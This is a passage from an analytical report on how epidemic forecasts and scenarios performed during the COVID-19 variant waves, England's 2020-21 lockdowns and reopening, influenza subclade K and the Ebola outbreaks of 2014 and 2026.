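| New infections a day at the peak | 0.36% of people | 0.54% of people |
| Infected during the wave | 24% of people | 36% of people |

The second wave is 50% larger because the variant has 50% more people to infect. Keeling and Dyson derive the general result that, for a given early growth rate and infectious period, the peak is proportional to the share of the population susceptible at the start. Hospital admissions may differ by less, since people with some immunity are less likely to become severely ill.

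Whether a variant spreads faster because it is more transmissible or because it escapes immunity hardly matters for a four-week forecast made early in the wave, when few people have yet been infected and cases grow at the same rate under either explanation. It does matter for a forecast of the peak. Separating the two causes takes other evidence, such as antibody tests or the rate of reinfection, and the answer depends on how many people were immune to begin with. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* estimated Omicron's growth advantage over Delta in Gauteng, South Africa, at 0.24 a day. Different mixtures of transmissibility and escape could explain that advantage, depending on whether 40, 60 or 80 per cent of people were assumed to be immune to Delta.

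A variant's growth advantage from immune escape changes as immunity changes, so an estimate from one country may not hold in another. In early December 2021, Omicron's growth advantage in England was about 0.4 per day.

### Forecasts when Alpha, Delta and Omicron took over

Forecasts made from total cases often failed while a new variant was taking over, as with Alpha in Germany and Poland and with Delta and Omicron in the United States. England's modellers knew about Omicron's growth from the start but still could not predict the peak. In mid-December 2021, the University of Warwick's projections ranged from 1,500 hospital admissions a day, if controls were strict and Omicron was one fifth as severe as Delta, to 25,000 if controls were limited and it was equally severe. Keeling and Dyson later refitted the model to data from successive dates. When they assumed that Omicron differed from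 Delta only in transmissibility, the model followed admissions well until about 6 January but always predicted far too high a peak. When they also estimated severity, infectious period and immune escape, most projections captured the peak only once the data ran to 11 January, when the wave was already turning.

Several assumptions were wrong at once. Omicron was about half as severe as Delta, and its infections seem to have been shorter. At a growth rate of 0.4 a day, R is 7.4 if the generation interval is five days but only 3.3 if it is three, and a lower R means a smaller wave. Booster vaccinations also roughly tripled, peaking at over 850,000 a day. Omicron's growth advantage halved around 13 December in every region of England, which suggests a national change in behaviour. Keeling and Dyson consider this change arguably the most important factor.

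Two American studies tested whether variant data improve forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Du and colleagues added variant-specific case counts to a machine-learning model for 39 states. These counts began to improve forecasts within two weeks of Delta's average share passing 15 per cent, especially three and four weeks ahead. Once Delta or Omicron reached 100 per cent, the model with variant data did worse than the one without. The test assumed a data delay of only seven days, so forecasters could not have achieved these results with the data they had at the time.

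*Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (Osthus, Murph and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models over the period from June 2020 to December 2022. In each pair, one model forecast total cases and the other forecast each variant separately and added the results. Variant data improved the score in all four pairs. The best of the eight models, which used variant data, had a weighted interval score of 0.63 relative to a no-change baseline, and the worst, which did not, scored 0.77. Part of that gap comes from different training data. The comparison again used final sequence data that nobody had at the time.

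The gains from variant data came mainly when cases were falling or about to fall. When cases were rising, the models without variant data did about as well, or had slightly lower average error. This limits the value of variant data for a hospital that wants warning of a new wave. It may be because a new variant's case series is short and noisy during its rise.

The best evidence for an early warning comes from real-time forecasts in Australia, which Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluate in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*. On 11 June 2022, the national forecasts showed cases falling in all eight states and territories. Five days later, the team received sequencing data from New South Wales and estimated the advantage of Omicron BA.5 over the earlier forms. Their next forecasts showed cases rising everywhere, although reported cases did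 not yet show any sign of a rise. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. This is a single episode, but it is a real instance of the two-strain example, and the forecasters published their forecasts before they knew the outcome.

The same team predicted Omicron BA.1 peaks about two weeks too late, partly because their models overestimated protection from vaccines. Their Delta forecasts were good. Australia had very few infections before Delta arrived, so no declining strain hid Delta's growth.

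A forecast for several months also has to allow for variants that do not exist yet. Yang and Shaman (2023), in *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast*, made retrospective forecasts up to 26 weeks ahead for ten American states. They compared a version that assumed no new variants with one that slightly raised susceptibility and transmissibility at times when new variants seemed likely, such as after a large wave. For cases, the second version improved the logarithmic score by up to 119 per cent in the Delta wave and 37 per cent in the Omicron wave, but made almost no difference before the first major variants. Yang and Shaman wrote these rules after seeing the waves, so the improvement is probably overstated.

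### Influenza subclade K in 2025–26

In the summer of 2025, subclade K, a new branch of influenza A(H3N2), began to replace other A(H3N2) viruses. Its share in Europe rose from under 1 per cent in early July to 94 per cent by mid-December. Health agencies had already chosen the winter's vaccine strains, and antibodies from ferrets infected with those strains reacted weakly to subclade K. Australia had just had one of its worst influenza seasons on record, and Japan's had started early. But *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* reported that vaccination was still preventing 72 to 75 per cent of hospital attendances and admissions in children and 32 to 39 per cent in adults, which is normal for influenza.

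In early December, England had between 1,500 and 2,000 influenza patients in hospital. NHS England's director for urgent care said predictions were for 5,000 to 8,000, as Bro Radio reported in *Up to 8000 people could need hospital care*. Two recent bad winters had each peaked at about 5,400. On 11 December, NHS England's *NHS facing worst case scenario December amid super flu surge* (2025) reported an average of 2,660 patients, up 55 per cent in a week, with "no peak in sight". If that growth had continued, there would have been about 6,400 patients after two weeks and 15,400 after four.

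Growth slowed almost immediately. *Hospitals 'on high alert' as flu cases hit record levels* (Smail, 2025) put the number at 3,140 a week later, up 18 per cent. The official *National flu and COVID-19 surveillance report* (2025) for the same week described the admission rate as stable, at 10.32 per 100,000 people compared with 10.19 the week before. The record was for that time of year, and the season had started about a month early.

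In *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season*, Hay, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026) interpreted the season more cautiously. They had given part of this interpretation to the Department of Health in November. R had peaked at 1.49 in early October, compared with 1.53 in the 2014–15 season and 1.33 in 2022–23, so the growth was early but not unusually fast. They used a transmission model to compare possible causes with a baseline resembling 2022–23, which peaked on 26 December.

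| Change from baseline | Weekly cases at peak | Date of peak | Total infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer people immune | +23% | 12 December | +32% |
| 10% fewer people immune | +39% | 5 December | +54% |
| 20% fewer people immune | +94% | 14 November | +89% |
| R₀ of 2.2 instead of 1.9 | +4% | 5 December | +22% |
| Epidemic starts two weeks earlier | −21% | 19 December | No change |

By December the team could rule out a 20 per cent loss of immunity, because an epidemic under that assumption would already have peaked. They could not use case data to distinguish between the other explanations. An earlier start made the peak lower in the model because the autumn school holiday interrupted the growth. The team matched the baseline to past data by eye and left out vaccination, so the percentages are rough.

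The season was milder than the warnings had suggested. Reported cases in England peaked below the 2022–23 level. *The 'Super Flu' That Wasn't* (Makhoul, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly admissions in Scotland peaked at 1,054, compared with 1,600 the winter before, and that deaths fell from 599 to 466. CDC classed the American season as moderate. The virus partly escaped immunity, and *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* reports that vaccination prevented only 23.5 per cent of laboratory-confirmed infections among outpatients in Beijing. But weak antibody reactions in ferrets did not mean an equally large loss of protection in people, who also have immunity from past infections and from cells that attack the virus. A forecaster with only the laboratory results could have published projections for a 5, 10 and 20 per cent loss of immunity,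 then withdrawn the 20 per cent projection when the epidemic had not peaked by the end of November.

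## England in 2020 and 2021: projections across lockdowns and reopening

Between September 2020 and December 2021, England went through two lockdowns, reopened in four steps and faced three new variants. Contacts, immunity and the virus often changed at the same time, so this period is a hard test for conditional forecasts. Most official forecasts came from the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational subgroup (SPI-M-O), a committee of modellers that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers. SPI-M-O published medium-term projections, which extended the current trend, and separate scenarios for what might happen when restrictions changed.

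### Medium-term projections

From late August 2020, SPI-M-O projected hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths up to six weeks ahead. According to SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020), these projections showed how the epidemic would develop if current trends continued and policy and behaviour did not change. They also left out some recent changes, because the data could not yet fully reflect transmission in the previous two to three weeks.

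R could still change when the teams continued the trend. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* that the teams assumed no changes except in population immunity. The teams received expected vaccination rates, and the organisers asked them to include known events such as school terms.

Each team submitted 19 percentiles of its forecast, from the 5th to the 95th. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each set and averaged the curves, giving every model equal weight. If one model predicted about 500 admissions and another about 1,000, the combined interval covered both. The organisers needed at least three models, and excluded a model only if it contained a clear error or broke basic epidemiological principles. SPI-M-O then reviewed the result and SAGE agreed it. In early 2021 a group at the UK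 Health Security Agency took over the work.

Ministers' advisers used the projections to judge current policy and the NHS used them to plan beds, so the projections had to work as forecasts. *Real-time nowcasting and forecasting of COVID-19 dynamics in England* describes one contributing model, whose results also helped Public Health England to schedule children's planned operations. In its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* of 30 September 2020, SPI-M-O compared projections from five models with the government's agreed worst case and concluded that the epidemic was likely to exceed it within two weeks.

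Manley and colleagues scored the combined projections from November 2021 to December 2022. England had almost no legal restrictions in that period, so the assumption of unchanged policy mostly held. Turning points were still hard to forecast, as they were for influenza. The projections were least accurate around peaks and troughs, and every model tended to predict too many admissions, especially near the peaks.

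### EpiBeds and the end of the second lockdown

*EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the models behind the projections. The model simulates infections in the community, then follows patients through ordinary wards and intensive care to recovery or death. The team fitted it to daily admissions, occupied beds, intensive care beds and hospital deaths. They let the transmission rate change only on chosen dates, usually those of major policy changes, and normally on one more date three weeks before the latest data. They forecast by holding the last fitted rate constant for two weeks. When they knew policy was about to change, they often sent SPI-M-O extra scenarios, each with a different value of R from the date of the change.

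To test the model, the team made forecasts for the 1st and 15th of each month from April to December 2020, using the data available at the time. The 1 December forecast completely missed the trend. England's second lockdown ended the next day, and in 2021 the team wrote that they had expected the miss because they knew transmission would not stay at its lockdown level. In the 2022 version of *EpiBeds*, they called the miss only partly expected, adding that transmission had probably been rising before the lockdown ended because behaviour was changing and the Alpha variant was spreading.

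The model's delays support this second explanation. It assumes an average of about ten days between infection and hospital admission, so people infected on 2 December would typically have been admitted around 12 December, close to the end of the forecast. Most of the unexpected admissions were therefore probably people infected during the lockdown. When the team later fitted the model to data for the whole of 2020, it estimated R at 0.80 from 5 November and 1.15 from 18 November. The second estimate also covers the first week after the lockdown, so it does not show exactly when R changed. But the status-quo assumption had probably failed before the forecast began, although hospital data did not yet show it.

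Over the whole test, the 90 per cent intervals contained 76 per cent of observations for admissions, 80 per cent for beds, 73 per cent for intensive care beds and 80 per cent for deaths. Overton and colleagues call these figures only "moderately informative", because they depend on how often policy changed in 2020. For example, a model's intervals might contain 90 per cent of observations when transmission is steady and 25 per cent when it changes during the forecast. Coverage would then be 77 per cent, which is EpiBeds' overall figure, if transmission changed during one forecast in five, and 58 per cent if it changed during half of them. Coverage also depends on when the change occurs, since a lockdown on the second day of a forecast has longer to affect admissions than one on the twelfth.

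Some errors had causes other than policy changes. In September and October 2020, infections moved from younger to older people, who were less likely to enter intensive care and more likely to die. EpiBeds had no age groups, so it predicted too many intensive care patients and too few deaths. The interval from 1 April 2020 was too wide to be useful because it included both a growing and a shrinking epidemic.

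### Six projections for reopening

In February 2021, during the third lockdown, the government set out the Roadmap, a plan to reopen England in four steps. Schools reopened on 8 March (Step 1), shops and outdoor hospitality on 12 April (Step 2), and indoor hospitality on 17 May (Step 3). Step 4 would remove all legal limits on social contact no earlier than 21 June. Teams at the University of Warwick, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) projected the possible effects of each step.

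*Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) compares Warwick's six sets of projections with what happened. The table shows the central assumption about how much two vaccine doses reduced the risk of hospital admission.

| Date | Mixing after each step | Vaccine protection | Variant | Actual admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
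| 6 February | Jumps | 88% | Alpha | Similar in scale |
| 29 March | Jumps | 90% | Alpha | Very close until late July |
| 4 May | Jumps | 90% | Alpha | Higher than projected |
| 8 June | Jumps | 90–91% | Delta | Lower than projected |
| 6 July | Rises over months | 94–98% | Delta | Mostly within a very wide range |
| 12 October | Rises over months | 95%, then wanes | Delta | Higher than projected |

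The March projection was the most accurate, but partly by luck. Warwick assumed that people would return to normal mixing much faster than they did, which biased the projection upwards. The projection also left out Delta, which was about 67 per cent more transmissible than Alpha, and this biased it downwards. People's caution would have had to keep transmission 40 per cent below the assumed level to cancel Delta's advantage exactly. Howerton and Lessler describe this kind of offsetting error.

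Errors also offset each other in the February projection. Leaving out the Delta variant and assuming faster vaccination than occurred lowered its estimates, while assuming too much mixing and too little vaccine protection raised them. Both projections overestimated deaths, probably because treatment had improved.

The errors no longer cancelled out in May 2021. In that month's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions*, SPI-M-O called its central scenarios more optimistic than before, mainly because new evidence showed that vaccinated people passed on the virus less. Warwick again assumed too much mixing, which should have made its projection too high. But Delta took over within weeks, and admissions began to climb while the median projection stayed roughly flat. The model projected an R close to 1, where even a small error can make the difference between flat admissions and exponential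 growth.

By June the model included Delta, with an advantage over Alpha of 56 per cent. That figure was slightly too low, so it can't explain why the central projection was too high. One cause was Warwick's assumption that two doses cut the risk of admission with Delta by 90 per cent for AstraZeneca and 91 per cent for Pfizer. A month later the estimates were 94 and 98 per cent. For the same exposure to the virus, the later estimates mean 40 per cent fewer admissions among people with two AstraZeneca doses and 78 per cent fewer among those with two Pfizer doses. Under the most optimistic vaccine assumptions, the June model's 95 per cent interval contained the data until September.

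The other cause was mixing. Warwick assumed that transmission would jump by 47 per cent on the day of Step 4. It also expected people to become less careful after Step 3, but they became more careful in early June as news of Delta spread.

In October, the model extended a recent decline in admissions and missed a rise later that month. Keeling and colleagues also attribute the miss to a slight bias in their estimates of people's caution and a lack of data on waning immunity. *SAGE 96 minutes* (2021) listed Delta remaining dominant among the conditions of the winter scenarios, an assumption that failed when Omicron spread. SAGE had concluded from those scenarios that admissions above the January 2021 peak were increasingly unlikely. That conclusion still held, as the first Omicron wave peaked at a weekly average of about 2,040 admissions a day, compared with 4,134 at the January peak.

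Keeling and colleagues judge the projections useful because hospital data up to September 2021 generally fell inside the 95 per cent intervals. But they were assessing their own model, mostly by eye. They also inferred people's caution from the same epidemic data, so their estimate of caution includes the effect of anything else that reduced transmission, such as testing or masks. Google's data on workplaces and stations followed a similar pattern to the inferred caution in London but matched it less well in the North West. The finding that people returned to normal slowly is therefore more reliable than the estimated size of any single change in caution.

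### July 2021

The government postponed Step 4 from 21 June to 19 July. By then the modellers had better estimates of vaccine protection, and the CoMix survey showed that adults' contacts had changed little since before Step 3. Warwick therefore replaced the sudden jump in mixing with a gradual return to normal. SPI-M-O's summary of 7 July (2021) gives these peaks under the central vaccine assumptions:

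| Time taken to return to pre-pandemic behaviour | Peak daily admissions |
|---|---|
| About seven months | 500–950 |
| One month | 1,300–4,800 |

Imperial and LSHTM still assumed a sudden or nearly sudden change on 19 July. In Imperial's central scenario, contacts roughly doubled. When its team instead assumed a gradual rise until 1 September, the peak was lower and broader.

Cases in England peaked on 16 July, three days before restrictions ended, and then fell sharply, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021). Keeling and colleagues attribute much of the swing to two events that none of Warwick's scenarios included: a sudden rise in mixing during the European football championship in June and early July, and then a wave of isolation alerts from the NHS app, so large that newspapers called it the "pingdemic".

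Keeling and colleagues say that nobody could have foreseen the size of these changes. That seems fair, but the direction of the second change was easier to anticipate. The app sent more alerts when people met more often and when more of them were infected, so a large wave was bound to put more people into isolation. SPI-M-O's central scenarios assumed that behaviour would not change as infections rose. A scenario in which isolation increased with cases would have tested that assumption.

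Admissions then stayed on a plateau for about four months instead of rising to a single tall peak. Even at their low point in late November, they were about 640 a day. In a review that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has since published, SPI-M-O found that August's admissions were within the range of some scenarios. Occupied beds and deaths were lower than expected under the central vaccine assumptions. Keeling and colleagues say that patients were also staying in hospital for slightly less time.

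Three pieces of evidence suggest that contacts rose more slowly than the sudden-change scenarios assumed. CoMix had found little change in contacts after Step 3, although that was before the last restrictions ended. Of Warwick's July scenarios, the one with a slow decline in caution came closest to the behaviour the team later inferred. Imperial's team also assumed more gradual changes when they refitted their model to data up to 23 August. The Warwick and Imperial results depend on epidemic data, so they can't separate the effect of fewer meetings from that of more testing and isolation. Together, the three are good evidence against a sudden return to normal, but weaker evidence about how many contacts people had.

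SAGE had recognised this possibility before 19 July. A record from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) shows that SAGE had high confidence that the peak would be much lower if behaviour returned to normal gradually, whatever the law allowed. The July scenarios therefore addressed the right question, but their peaks ranged from about 500 to 4,800 admissions a day, so it would have been surprising if the outcome had fallen outside them. A hospital could have used the scenarios to decide what to monitor, but the range was too wide to show how many beds to open.

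### Scenarios read as predictions

Critics argue that the modellers' scenarios were too pessimistic, were read as predictions, and pushed the government towards tighter restrictions. Keeling and colleagues reply that the projections were "what if" scenarios, not forecasts, and that the intervals of a true forecast would probably have been too wide to be useful. The published wording supports this reply in some cases and the critics in others.

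The critics' best example is a chart of winter deaths "if no changes in policy or behaviour", which officials showed at a televised press conference on 31 October 2020, five days before the second lockdown (slides reproduced by American Rhetoric, 2020). SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) described a December peak of about 2,000 deaths a day and called the scenarios "not precise predictions". But even as a scenario, the chart was out of date when the public saw it, because the teams had run their models between 9 and 19 October and left out the regional tiers of restrictions that began in the middle of that month. Later EpiBeds estimates of R were about 1.5 before the tiers and 1.2 after them.

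There was a case for a lockdown even without that chart. An expert told the Science Media Centre (2020) that admissions were still doubling every 17 days under the tiers, and that the latest projections showed the second wave would exceed the first without further action. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement* (2020) of 28 October warned that several regions might pass their first-wave peaks within weeks, possibly even if strict measures were imposed immediately.

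SPI-M-O gave mixed messages about its medium-term projections in October 2020. *Medium-term projections* (2020) warned that they were "not forecasts or predictions", but a set of slides from the same month, *Medium-Term Projections* (2020), called them the committee's "best assessment of the potential trajectory of the epidemic". SPI-M-O also recommended them for understanding the near future, assuming no further changes in policy or behaviour. Many readers will treat a committee's best assessment as a forecast, which is fairly reasonable for the first two weeks, when assuming no change is usually good enough. The modellers' case that the projections were not forecasts is much stronger for weeks three to six.

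For the Roadmap, the wording about scenarios was mostly clear. In July, SPI-M-O said that nobody could project which scenario was likely to occur, and it gave the scenarios no probabilities. SPI-M-O's June summary (2021) opened more forcefully, stating that all modelling of a 21 June reopening showed "a large resurgence in infections and admissions". It added that the wave could be considerably smaller or larger than earlier ones, and it listed the assumptions. However, the central scenarios all assumed the sudden jump in mixing, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

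Both summaries also contained ordinary predictions. In June SPI-M-O expected admissions to "rapidly increase", and in July it said that infections would "almost certainly remain extremely high" for at least the rest of the summer. Anyone judging the modellers should score these statements as forecasts, because the defence that scenarios are not forecasts does not apply to them.

The modelling clearly influenced policy, as the government intended when it requested the work. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, SPI-M-O itself neither made nor suggested policy decisions. But in its June summary it said that delaying Step 4 by four weeks would cut peak admissions by a third to a half, and the government then did so. Individual modellers went further than SPI-M-O. For example, a member of the LSHTM team called a delay "sensible" in *Modelling Step 4 of the UK Government's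 Spring 2021 "Roadmap"* (2021).

Using scenarios to compare two dates is more defensible than using them to predict a peak. In Warwick's projections, delaying Step 4 by four weeks reduced admissions by a similar proportion whether vaccine protection was high or low, so an error in the assumed protection mattered less. The comparison still assumed that mixing would jump suddenly at Step 4. If people were going to change their behaviour slowly whichever date the government chose, the delay probably prevented fewer admissions than projected. Nobody can check this directly, because England did not reopen on 21 June.

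## Ebola in 2014 and 2026: projections that assumed a weak response

Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill or have died. Isolating patients and burying the dead safely can therefore stop an epidemic, and any projection depends on how well a country will do both. CDC has twice projected what would happen if the response stayed weak, for Liberia and Sierra Leone in September 2014 and for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in June 2026. Both times, reported cases stayed far below the highest projections, which could mean that the warnings prompted a stronger response or that the models were wrong.

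### 1.4 million cases by January 2015

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) describes the spreadsheet model behind CDC's first projection. The model divides patients into those in treatment units, those at home with precautions against transmission, and those at home without them. The team fitted it to cases reported up to late August, when the total was doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. They then projected cases forward, assuming that nobody would add interventions or change their behaviour.

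| Total cases by | Reported | Corrected for under-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2014 | 8,000 | 21,000 |
| 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | 1.4 million |

CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) explains that experts thought patients were using about 2.5 times as many beds on 28 August as the model predicted, so CDC multiplied all reported cases by 2.5. This correction, based on an estimate of beds in use on a single day, added 850,000 cases to the headline figure. By January 2015, CDC had lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone (*Questions and Answers*, 2015).

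The epidemic ended in 2016 with just over 28,000 reported cases. The comparable projection is the 550,000, not the 1.4 million, and it was about 20 times too high even though the final total also includes Guinea and covers another year.

The growth rate was also uncertain, although Meltzer and colleagues treated the gap between the two columns as the range of uncertainty. They expected Liberia to have 6,000 reported cases by the end of September. If that number kept doubling every 20 days, it would reach about 290,000 by 20 January, or more than a million if it doubled every 15 days.

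The model did well over a short period. Its estimates for 9 September in Liberia and 13 September in Sierra Leone, 11 and 16 days after the latest data, were within 9 per cent of the reported totals. The January estimate was for 145 days ahead. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that about three months might be a better limit, and wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as countries carried out the measures they had just announced.

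The same report also estimated the effect of delay, which was more useful to governments deciding how fast to act. In one set of scenarios, the share of patients in treatment units rose gradually to 70 per cent. If the increase began on 23 September, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178, and with a two-month delay new cases reached 10,184 a day by 20 January. Like the comparison of England's reopening dates, this one depends less on the exact growth rate than a single projected total does.

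### Two reliable weeks in Sierra Leone

A team at LSHTM made weekly forecasts during the same epidemic. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) evaluates those for Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone that includes the capital. The team's model let the past transmission rate drift at random. Of the 16 ways tested to project that rate forward, the best was to hold it at its latest value.

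| Weeks ahead | Signs of wrong uncertainty | Forecast probability above the outcome | Average error, model | Average error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 56% | 42 cases | 47 cases |
| 2 | None | 60% | 65 cases | 61 cases |
| 3 | Some | 65% | 93 cases | 71 cases |

An unbiased forecast would put 50 per cent of its probability above the outcome. These forecasts put more there, and the share grew with the horizon, reaching 72 per cent at five weeks. In the bias measure that Funk and colleagues use, this is a rise from 12 to 44 per cent. From four weeks on, every version gave unreliable probabilities. A forecast of no change had a smaller error from the second week on, but its intervals were much too narrow.

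The forecasts were too high because transmission kept falling. The median estimate of R was 1.3 in early November, 0.9 in early December and 0.6 in early January, and a model that holds R constant does not account for these falls. Ebola's long generation interval should allow forecasts further ahead than for COVID-19, but not if R drops by a third in a month.

Funk and colleagues sensibly published forecasts only up to three weeks ahead, but the version they published added random noise to each run and gave unreliable probabilities even one week ahead. They say they would have noticed this and switched to a better version if they had scored their forecasts during the epidemic.

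### CDC's scenarios for the DRC

On 15 May 2026, the DRC and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. CDC published its scenarios three weeks later, when the DRC had 452 confirmed cases, according to ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026).

Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, describe the method:

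1. Start with one person infected by an animal, who infects a random number of others. Each of them does the same. The median R₀, the average number infected when nobody is immune and there are no controls, was 2.51 in the main analysis.
2. Keep only simulations that match the assumed number of deaths by 24 May, with the first death by 24 April. The team did this for 50, 100 and 200 deaths, because the DRC had reported 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones.
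3. From 24 May, isolate 20, 50, 70 or 95 per cent of people with symptoms, on average two days after they fall ill. People in isolation infect nobody.
4. Count cases and deaths up to 22 August, 90 days later.

The table shows results for 50 deaths, with 500 simulations in each row. The values of R are approximate and come from multiplying 2.51 by the share of patients not isolated.

| Patients isolated | R | At least 20,000 cases | At least 4,000 deaths |
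|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% of simulations | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1% | 3% |

CDC used 10,000 and 20,000 cases as boundaries to sort its simulations by size, not as the ends of a prediction interval. Some results were much lower than 10,000, and with 70 per cent isolation, 94 per cent of simulations stayed under that figure. News reports nevertheless summarised the scenarios as a range from 10,000 cases to more than 20,000, as in AP's *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (2026).

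The outbreak's starting size affected the projections nearly as much as isolation did. If 200 people had died by 24 May, 42 per cent of simulations reached 10,000 cases even with 70 per cent isolation. CDC gave no probabilities for the three death counts or the four isolation levels.

In CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), the head of CDC's forecasting centre told reporters that "a scenario is not a forecast." At the same briefing, the manager of CDC's Ebola response said that actual isolation was probably towards the lower end of the scenarios. All the scenarios assumed that isolation had started 12 days before publication, so the more hopeful ones were already out of date. A reader who combined the two officials' statements would reasonably conclude that CDC expected something close to the 20 per cent scenario, and therefore a very large outbreak.

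### Comparing the scenarios with reported cases

The scenarios ended on 22 August, so they should be judged as of that date. The table combines the July count from *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) with later counts from WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026) and its notices titled *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

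| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | New cases per day since previous row | Health zones affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | 2,073 | | 45 | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 96 | 49 | WHO |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 83 | 57 (23 August) | WHO |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 70 | 60 | WHO |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 70 | 68 | WHO |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 62 | 69 | WHO |

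On 22 August the confirmed total was little more than a quarter of 20,000. The November and December totals lie between 10,000 and 20,000, but they came about three months too late to count as a success for the projection.

However, CDC simulated every case, while WHO counted only laboratory-confirmed cases. The true total on 22 August was above 10,000 if laboratories confirmed fewer than 55 per cent of cases, and above 20,000 if they confirmed fewer than 28 per cent.

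Deaths give a rough idea of how many cases laboratories missed. By 22 August there were 2,642 confirmed deaths, or 48 per cent of confirmed cases. Bundibugyo virus killed about 32 per cent of reported patients in Uganda in 2007, according to Mwenebitu and colleagues. At that rate, 2,642 deaths would imply about 8,300 cases, and more after adding unrecorded deaths and patients who were still ill. The virus may have killed a larger share this time, because many patients reached care late or not at all, which would lower the estimate. A true total of around 10,000 is therefore plausible, but it could have reached 20,000 only if laboratories had also missed many deaths.

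The death count was between CDC's boundaries of 2,000 and 4,000. In simulations where 70 per cent of patients were isolated, only 7 per cent ended in that range with 50 initial deaths, and 17 per cent did with 100. The outcome looks worse than the scenarios with 70 per cent isolation and better than those with 20 per cent, but the total doesn't establish how many patients were isolated, because a larger outbreak in May with better isolation could have produced the same number of deaths.

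CDC's report also warned that the outbreak could become the second largest Ebola outbreak in history within three months if isolation was poor. It had become the second largest by 22 August.

### Isolation, insecurity and new health zones

Nobody seems to have measured the share of patients isolated within two days, which was the assumption that mattered most. The nearest substitute is the place of death. In the week to 23 August, 57 per cent of confirmed deaths (171 of 302) happened at home or in ordinary health facilities, compared with 63 per cent (452 of 720) in the three weeks to 17 November, according to WHO (2026).

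These figures understate isolation among all patients, because those who reach a treatment centre are more likely to survive. Even so, 70 per cent isolation is hard to believe. About half of confirmed patients died, and 43 per cent of those deaths occurred in treatment centres, so nearly every survivor would have had to be isolated to reach 70 per cent. Patients would also have had to enter isolation within about two days, and laboratories would have had to miss very few cases.

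The DRC had enough beds and tests nationally in August, but often not where patients needed them. Only 65 per cent of 1,308 beds were occupied, yet several centres in Ituri, the worst-affected province, were full. Haut-Uélé province had no standard Ebola treatment centre in any of its six affected health zones. Laboratories could test more than 3,000 samples a day but received 400 to 500. Each day, health workers saw 82 to 86 per cent of the contacts they were following, below the 95 per cent target, and the rate was no better in the autumn.

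CDC's model doesn't represent geography or armed conflict, so insecurity could affect its results only through the isolation level. By November, WHO called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The outbreak also kept spreading to places with little capacity to isolate patients. A single isolation level for the whole country, fixed from 24 May, described these conditions poorly.

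Even so, the epidemic stopped accelerating. WHO counted 1,782 cases in the three weeks to 23 August, down from 1,839 in the previous three weeks, which suggests a national R close to 1. As in Veneto, the average combined opposite local trends. Cases fell by 13 per cent in Ituri but rose by 33 per cent in Nord-Kivu and 122 per cent in Haut-Uélé. WHO warned that late reports might explain the small national decline.

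With an R₀ of 2.51, health workers would have to isolate about 60 per cent of patients to bring R down to 1. If the share they actually isolated was lower, then R₀ was below 2.51, people were avoiding contact with the sick, or health workers were missing a growing share of cases. CDC listed the first two possibilities among the limitations of its analysis. Immunity probably does not explain the difference at the level of whole provinces, because so few people had caught the virus.

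### Projections made in July

Mwenebitu and colleagues projected the outbreak from data up to 14 July. They used two S-shaped curves that level off at a final total and a straight line that added 47.6 cases a day.

| Total confirmed cases | 14 August | 14 October | 14 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2,388 | 2,434 | 2,435 |
| Gompertz curve | 2,898 | 3,428 | 3,508 |
| Same daily increase | 3,550 | 6,456 | 10,839 |

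All three were far too low. The DRC had 4,945 confirmed cases on 15 August, according to *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*. That was above 4,110, the top of the Gompertz curve's 95 per cent range for January. The straight line did best, but it predicted only about half of the new cases in the first month, and by 17 November the outbreak had passed the total the line projected for January.

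The curves assumed that growth in total cases would slow to a stop, and the growth rate had been falling. But this rate falls even when the number of new cases per day is constant, because the total keeps getting larger. At 47.6 new cases a day, the total grew by 3.4 per cent a day on 30 June and by 2.3 per cent on 14 July. New cases per day then roughly doubled in late July. Better testing may explain part of the increase, since the number of laboratories grew from 2 at the start to 22 by late August.

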